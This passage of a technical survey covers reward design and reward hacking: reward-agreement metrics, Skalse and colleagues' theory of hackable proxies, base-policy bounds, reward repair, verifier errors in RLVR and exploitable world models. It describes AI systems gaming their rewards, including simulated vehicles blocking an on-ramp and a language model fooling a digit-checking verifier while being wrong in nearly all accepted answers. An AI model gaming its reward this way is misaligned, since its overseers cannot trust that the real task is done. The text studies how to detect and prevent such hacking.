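Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. In their most direct test, labellers also compared two whole models that differed on three prompts. A method trained on the stated payments ranked higher a model that the labeller preferred or thought equally good in 90 per cent of 401 cases. The standard method, trained on plain comparisons, did so in 83 per cent. In full training runs, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 against 51.1 per cent, but weighting the cases by stated payment widened the gap to 56.7 against 52.8 per cent. Nobody paid, so the amounts depend on how well labellers reported their own valuations.

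The paper concludes that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers that measure how strong a preference is. Its uniqueness theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because the theorem uses a purely ordinal ranking of models. The missing information is how to trade off one prompt against another, and comparisons of whole models or of lotteries could supply it. Payments may still be more practical, since a labeller might need weeks to decide between two models.

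### Measuring how well a reward agrees

Designers also need a way to judge a reward function that fits some stated preferences and not others. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories, or of probability distributions over them, with the ranking by expected return. It is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation:

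σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Multiplying the reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the score, and neither does potential shaping if the distributions in each pair have the same starting states.

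In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Lowering the return of a crash below −90 would raise the score to 1.

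The researchers tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Each chose between pairs of reward functions under three conditions, for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. They could see a ranking of 12 trajectories, described as a domain expert's. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the score, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent with the score and a chart. Their average rating of the workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 without the score, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with the score and chart. They also finished faster with the score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

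The "expert" ranking in this study came from the same performance measure the researchers later used to judge the trained agents. The experiment shows that the score helps people use a good ranking, but not how well the score works when the ranking comes from a person with incomplete or mistaken preferences.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), used one team member's judgements of 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Eleven other practitioners, six with the score and five without it, then tuned the eight weights of the task's reward function. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time in the group with the score and 20 per cent in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors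 were 18 and 20 percentage points. Workload was 30 per cent lower with the score, although participants who had it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

The follow-up also turns the score into a training objective and proves that, in the limit where the objective matches the score exactly, a reward function is optimal if and only if it satisfies every stated preference. A designer can therefore use the score to find a reward function in the cone, but not to choose among those inside it. On the ranking π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₀₀, the rewards (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 0, 1) both score 1, but agents trained on them follow different policies.

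How well a high score predicts a trained agent's behaviour depends on how many comparisons the score is based on. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the score to filter reward functions that a language model had written for a racing game. The score needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably better than chance which trained agents an AI judge would prefer. The main experiments had collected at most 40, so the filter probably helped little. In the grid world, by contrast, scores from 12 ranked trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. A ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, and the grid world's reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so the comparisons have much less to determine.

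## Checking a proxy reward against the true one on a finite set of policies

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient lowers a reward function's score for every pair that it and a person rank in opposite ways. Skalse and colleagues study a stricter standard, which allows no opposite pairs at all. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, with a proxy, which the agent optimises in its place. The two are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

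J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

The two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return then can't lower the true return. Ties don't count as disagreements, so either reward may give equal returns to two policies even if the other ranks one above the other.

A designer who knows the proxy and true returns of every policy on a finite list can quickly check whether the two rewards are hackable. The designer sorts the policies from lowest to highest proxy return, then looks for one whose true return is lower than that of some policy with a strictly lower proxy return. The rewards are hackable exactly when such a policy exists.

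### Three policies

Three policies have 13 orderings if we count ties: six strict orders, six with one tied pair and one in which all three tie. Skalse and colleagues draw these orderings as a graph, with a line between any two that are unhackable. The ordering in which all three tie is unhackable with every other, but a reward function that ranks the policies equally is no use as a proxy. Among the other 12 orderings, 18 of the 66 pairs are unhackable.

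Any two different strict orders reverse some pair, so they are hackable. The strict order a > b > c is unhackable with only two of the others, a = b > c and a > b = c, which are also unhackable with each other. The earlier picture of a reward arrow turning in a plane shows why, since each strict order holds along one arc of directions with a tie at each end. No pair is reversed between the strict order and its two ties, or between the ties themselves, but turning the arrow past either tie reverses a pair.

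A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it keeps every tie, reverses no strict comparison and turns at least one strict comparison into a tie. This is a special case of unhackability. For example, a = b > c is a simplification of a > b > c, but a = b > c and a > b = c are not simplifications of each other, because each breaks the other's tie.

Unhackability is not transitive. For three policies a, b and c, the orderings a > b > c and b > a > c are each unhackable with respect to a = b > c, but they are hackable with respect to each other. So if a designer checks a new proxy only against an older, approved proxy, the new one may still be hackable with respect to the true reward.

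If neither reward function gives any two policies on the list the same value, the two functions are unhackable only if they rank the list in the same order. A reward function learned from data will rarely produce an exact tie by chance, so in practice the check mostly means testing whether the two orders are the same.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues use the cleaning robot to test two natural ways of simplifying a reward: leaving out some rooms and ignoring differences between rooms. The values in the table are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

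| True reward | Proxy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | Unhackable | The kitchen is worth 1, which can cancel a lead in the other rooms but not reverse it |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Hackable | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | Unhackable | Cleaning more rooms is always worth more, since even the two cheapest are worth 2.5 |
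| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Hackable | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, to the kitchen, worth 3 |

The proxy in the third row is a simplification of the true reward, which has no ties in that row for the proxy to break. The proxy in the first row is not a simplification, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the kitchen alone, and the true reward ties them. Although this proxy is unhackable, maximising it doesn't guarantee the highest true reward. A robot that maximises it has no reason to clean the kitchen, so it may earn only 2 of the 3 available.

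A proxy reward can put policies in the wrong order even when it follows the paper's rule of thumb, which is that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any detail the reward includes. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy leaves out the attic, giving 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks the kitchen alone above the attic and bedroom together, but their true values are 2 and 2.5.

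Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe exactly when their combined value is no greater than the smallest non-zero gap between the values of any two sets of the remaining rooms. This gap shrinks quickly as the number of rooms grows. If ten rooms are worth 10 in total and no two sets of them tie, their 1,024 different totals all lie between 0 and 10, so at least two of them differ by less than 0.01. Leaving out an eleventh room worth 0.01 then makes the proxy hackable.

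### When policies can randomise

Even the unhackable pairs in the table become hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability it chooses. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0). A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

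Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities.

The proof uses the same idea as the earlier argument about ranking all stochastic policies. From a policy inside the open set, the visit counts can be shifted slightly in every direction. If the two returns rise fastest in different directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other, so the rewards are hackable. If they rise fastest in the same direction, they rank all policies the same way, because both are linear in the visit counts.

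Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best still contain an open set. The nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with probability at least δ, also contain one for any δ below 1. Skalse's later online summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds a third example, the policies close to a given base policy.

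### The missing condition for finite sets

Finite sets of policies contain no open set, and the result for them is more hopeful. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if a finite set contains two policies with different visit counts, then for every reward function there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the set has two policies and the true reward ranks π above π′. A non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them, which makes the two rewards a hackable pair. The theorem also fails for three or more policies whose visit counts are distinct and lie on one line, because a non-trivial reward function can rank them only in one order or its reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) therefore adds the condition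 that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The original proof follows a continuous path from the true reward R to its negative, −R. Every strict comparison between policies reverses along the way, so there is a first point where one becomes a tie. The reward function at that point reverses none of R's strict comparisons but has a tie that R does not have, so it is unhackable with R and not equivalent to it. In the two-state example, raising the first entry of the rewards (−1, 3, 2, 1) to 0 ties π₀₀ with π₀₁ and does not change the rest of the order.

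The argument fails if all the policies tie at once, so the path from R to −R has to avoid every trivial reward function. These functions form a linear subspace of the space of rewards. If the subspace has at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space, the path can go around it, as a person can walk around a pole in a room. If it has only one dimension fewer, every path from R to −R crosses it.

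Skalse and colleagues find the size of this subspace by counting linearly independent visit-count vectors. Two different visit-count vectors are always linearly independent, because their entries have the same sum, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that the subspace is at least two dimensions smaller than the whole space. But that count is right only for rewards that give every policy a return of zero, and a trivial reward function only has to give every policy the same return. For example, the rewards (1, 1, 1, 1) give both π₀₀ and π₁₁ a return of 2, so they are trivial on this pair, but the count leaves them out.

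The correct condition for a reward function R to be trivial is that R · (F′ − F) = 0 for every pair of policies, where F and F′ are the two policies' vectors. The proof therefore depends on the number of linearly independent differences between the vectors. This number is their affine dimension, and it is always one less than the number of independent vectors. If the policies lie on a line, it is 1, and the trivial reward functions form a hyperplane that divides the space of reward functions in two. If the policies are not collinear, it is at least 2, and the rest of the original proof works.

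*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the error minor and the extra condition easy to satisfy. This is fair for long lists of policies, since three deterministic policies with distinct visit counts never lie on a line. But two policies always do, and designers often compare just two, such as a newly trained policy and the one it would replace.

An unhackable partner can be quite different from the original reward. In the cleaning example, a reward of 1 for every room is unhackable with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and a designer could write it down without knowing those values exactly. Skalse's summary instead describes the partner as essentially a small perturbation of the original reward, and so unlikely to be very helpful in practice. The greater difficulty with the finite case is that the guarantee no longer holds once the agent can choose a policy that isn't on the list.

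### Which rewards have a simplification

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test for whether a reward function has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. The designer groups the policies that tie under the reward function and subtracts visit counts within each group. Let z be the number of linearly independent differences, and let d be the dimension of the whole set of visit counts. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when z ≤ d − 2. The paper defines dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors, which makes d one too large, as in Theorem 2.

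The two-state example shows the error. Under the rewards (0, 3, 2, 1), only π₀₀ and π₀₁ tie, so z = 1. Three of the four visit-count vectors are linearly independent, so the condition read literally is 1 ≤ 3 − 2. This holds, so by the theorem, a non-trivial simplification should exist.

There isn't one. A simplification has to keep the tie between π₀₀ and π₀₁, and the dependence between the four returns then becomes

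J(π₁₁) = 0.5 J(π₀₀) + 0.5 J(π₁₀)

π₁₁ is always halfway between the tied pair and π₁₀, and any further tie makes all four policies tie. If d is the affine dimension, which is 2 here, the condition becomes 1 ≤ 0, which correctly rules out a simplification. The proof of Theorem 3 also works with this reading, because it assumes that a reward function is trivial only if its vector is zero, and this is true when d is the affine dimension.

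Corollary 3 states that a reward function with no ties on a set of at least two policies always has a non-trivial simplification. This again fails for two policies, where the only possible tie is the trivial one, and it also fails for three policies whose visit counts lie on a line. Like Theorem 2, the corollary needs visit counts that are not collinear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects only Theorem 2. The calculation above shows that Theorem 3 and Corollary 3 need the same correction, which neither paper mentions.

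The repaired test gives a sensible answer for the cleaning robot, whose eight policies have affine dimension 3. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, no two policies tie, so z = 0 and a simplification exists, such as a reward of 1 for each room. If every room is worth 1, the ties between policies that clean a single room already give z = 2, and no non-trivial simplification exists. Any candidate would have to reward each room equally, and every positive reward gives the original order. The literal version of the test, with d = 4, would wrongly predict a non-trivial simplification in this second case.

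### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues use Theorem 1 to argue against the common practice of writing a reward function for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without describing everything else that people care about. Such a reward is a proxy for one that encodes broad human values. The two aren't equivalent and neither is trivial, so they are hackable. The paper concludes that reward functions must encode broad values or risk being hacked, and that encoding them may be intractable.

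The paper therefore suggests alternatives to maximising a reward, including imitation learning, constraints and quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best. For learned rewards, it recommends training the policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. It also cautions against drawing strong conclusions because its definition is so strict.

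The definition of hackability counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, whether or not the disagreement is likely to cause harm. For example, suppose one policy washes the dishes and another leaves them dirty but solves climate change. The first has a higher return under a narrow reward for washing dishes, and the second has a higher return under a reward that reflects broad values, so this pair alone makes the two rewards hackable. But as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The harmful cases are policies with a high proxy return and a low true return, such as one that breaks vases on its way to the sink.

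Theorem 1 also gives no reason to prefer a broad reward to a narrow one. An attempt to encode human values is hackable whether it is slightly wrong or very wrong, unless it is exactly equivalent to the true reward. The theorem supports the claim that the way a designer writes a realistic reward function cannot by itself make it safe under unlimited optimisation. Showing that a particular narrow reward is dangerous also requires knowing which policies training is likely to find.

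A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. But early success is weak evidence of safety, because simple behaviours may raise both the proxy return and the true return at first and lead people to trust the proxy, until further optimisation lowers the true return.

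The paper proposes two ways to relax the definition. One ignores reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some ε, and the other accounts for how likely training is to reach the policies involved. Later work has developed both ideas.

### Comparing with a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a proxy relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The true and proxy rewards must have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. This definition doesn't count most harmless disagreements between the rewards as hacking, and it excludes proxies that were never any good, such as the negative of the true reward.

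The two-state example shows the difference. Let the base policy choose each action by a fair coin toss, and let the proxy be (0, 1, 0, 2). The best policy under the proxy is π₁₁. If the true reward is (0, 4, 0, 1), the correlation is about 0.41. The two rewards are hackable because π₀₁ ranks above π₁₀ under the proxy but below it under the true reward. However, optimising the proxy raises the true return from 2.5 to 3.5, so no hacking occurs in the newer sense. If the last true reward is −0.5 instead of 1, the correlation is still positive, at about 0.06, but π₁₁ lowers the true return from 1.75 to 1.25, which counts as hacking under both definitions.

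Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy return, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, gives a lower bound on the gain in true return. To see how this works, scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. A new policy can seek out states and actions where the error is high, but its average error is at most √χ², where

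χ² = Σ (μ′ − μ)²/μ

Here μ and μ′ are the visit counts of the base policy and the new policy, scaled to add up to 1. In these units, the true gain is therefore at least

[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r

In the example with correlation 0.41, moving from the coin-tosser to π₁₁ gives χ² = 1.5 and a proxy gain of 1.21. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.22 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.30. With a correlation of 0.06, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain.

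Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities, but this bound depends on visit counts. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties of both kinds in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training. In all four, optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true return below the base policy's, and penalties on changes in visit counts led to better true returns than penalties on changes in action probabilities. The approach depends on a good base policy, because a trained policy can beat a poor one and still be unacceptable, and a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the poor policy's behaviour.

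### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy, ask for preferences between its trajectories and those of the reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the proxy. They then train again on the corrected reward. In one environment, the proxy rewards average speed on a motorway, and the vehicles learn to block the on-ramp so that slower traffic can't merge. A penalty on a few transitions may be enough to remove such behaviour.

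If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is provably at least as high as the reference policy's. The corrected reward and the true reward are then unhackable on the set containing only those two policies. This is much weaker than unhackability on all policies, but it covers the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to replace the reference policy.

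The proof assumes noiseless preferences of a particular kind, a comparison of every pair of trajectories from the two policies, and a corrected reward that fits every preference. In the experiments, a program simulated noisy preferences from the true reward. The method still produced policies better than the reference in all four environments, and in three of them it beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. Each average comes from only three runs. In the glucose environment, training on the corrected reward for much longer eventually made the policy worse, as expected if the correction covers only the policies that training has reached so far.

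### When training itself finds the bad pair

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when training passes through a pair of policies that meets the 2022 definition. They study language models that learn from an automatic verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer. The proxy return is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, p. Some accepted answers are wrong, and q is their share among the accepted ones. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the true return is the share of correct answers, p(1 − q). Its rate of change is

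(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

Under an idealised form of training in which p always rises, the model gets worse while its reward improves if and only if the second term exceeds the first at some point. The outcome can depend on where training starts. In a simple simulated task, correctness rose throughout when 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30 per cent were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong. When the verifier accepts wrong answers, the model also produces more of them and so receives more reward for them, which reinforces them further.

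The researchers then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers also audited accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 97.2 per cent were correct. When they audited only a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2 per cent were correct. The researchers designed the task to invite this failure, so the results show how complete hacking can be but don't measure how common it is.

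Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's records would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no one could have found the problem from those records alone. Any check for hackability has the same limit, since it needs information about the true reward that the proxy does not contain.

### Errors in the agent's model of the world

An agent can also have the right reward function but a wrong model of how the environment behaves. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to this case. Two transition models are exploitable if, under the same reward function, they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. The counterpart of Theorem 1 is that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies equally.

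Returns are not linear in the transition probabilities, so the paper needs a different proof, and the corrected Theorem 2 has no counterpart for transition models. In an example with two states and two actions, the agent is equally likely to start in either state and gets a reward of 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1. The policy π₀₁, which takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, earns 1 at every step, and π₁₀ earns nothing, whatever the transitions are. π₀₀ earns 1 only in state 0, so it always ranks between them. Every model therefore gives the same order of these three policies, so no unexploitable model with a different order exists, even though the visit counts are never collinear.

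The paper gets a more useful result by ignoring small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if each prefers a different policy of some pair by more than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the models' next-state probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. Then no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

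H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11, so the discount factor can be at most about 0.91. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises H to about 33 and the limit on the discount factor to 0.97.

A similar bound for proxy rewards is easier to derive. If the proxy differs from the true reward by at most c for every state and action, no policy's return changes by more than c/(1 − γ). If one policy's return is higher than another's by more than ε under the true reward and lower by more than ε under the proxy, the changes in the two returns must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if c/(1 − γ) ≤ ε. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, no reversal is larger than 1 in both directions. The bound covers every policy, including stochastic ones, but it requires a proxy that is nearly right everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of hacking, the proxy is far from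 the true reward in some states.
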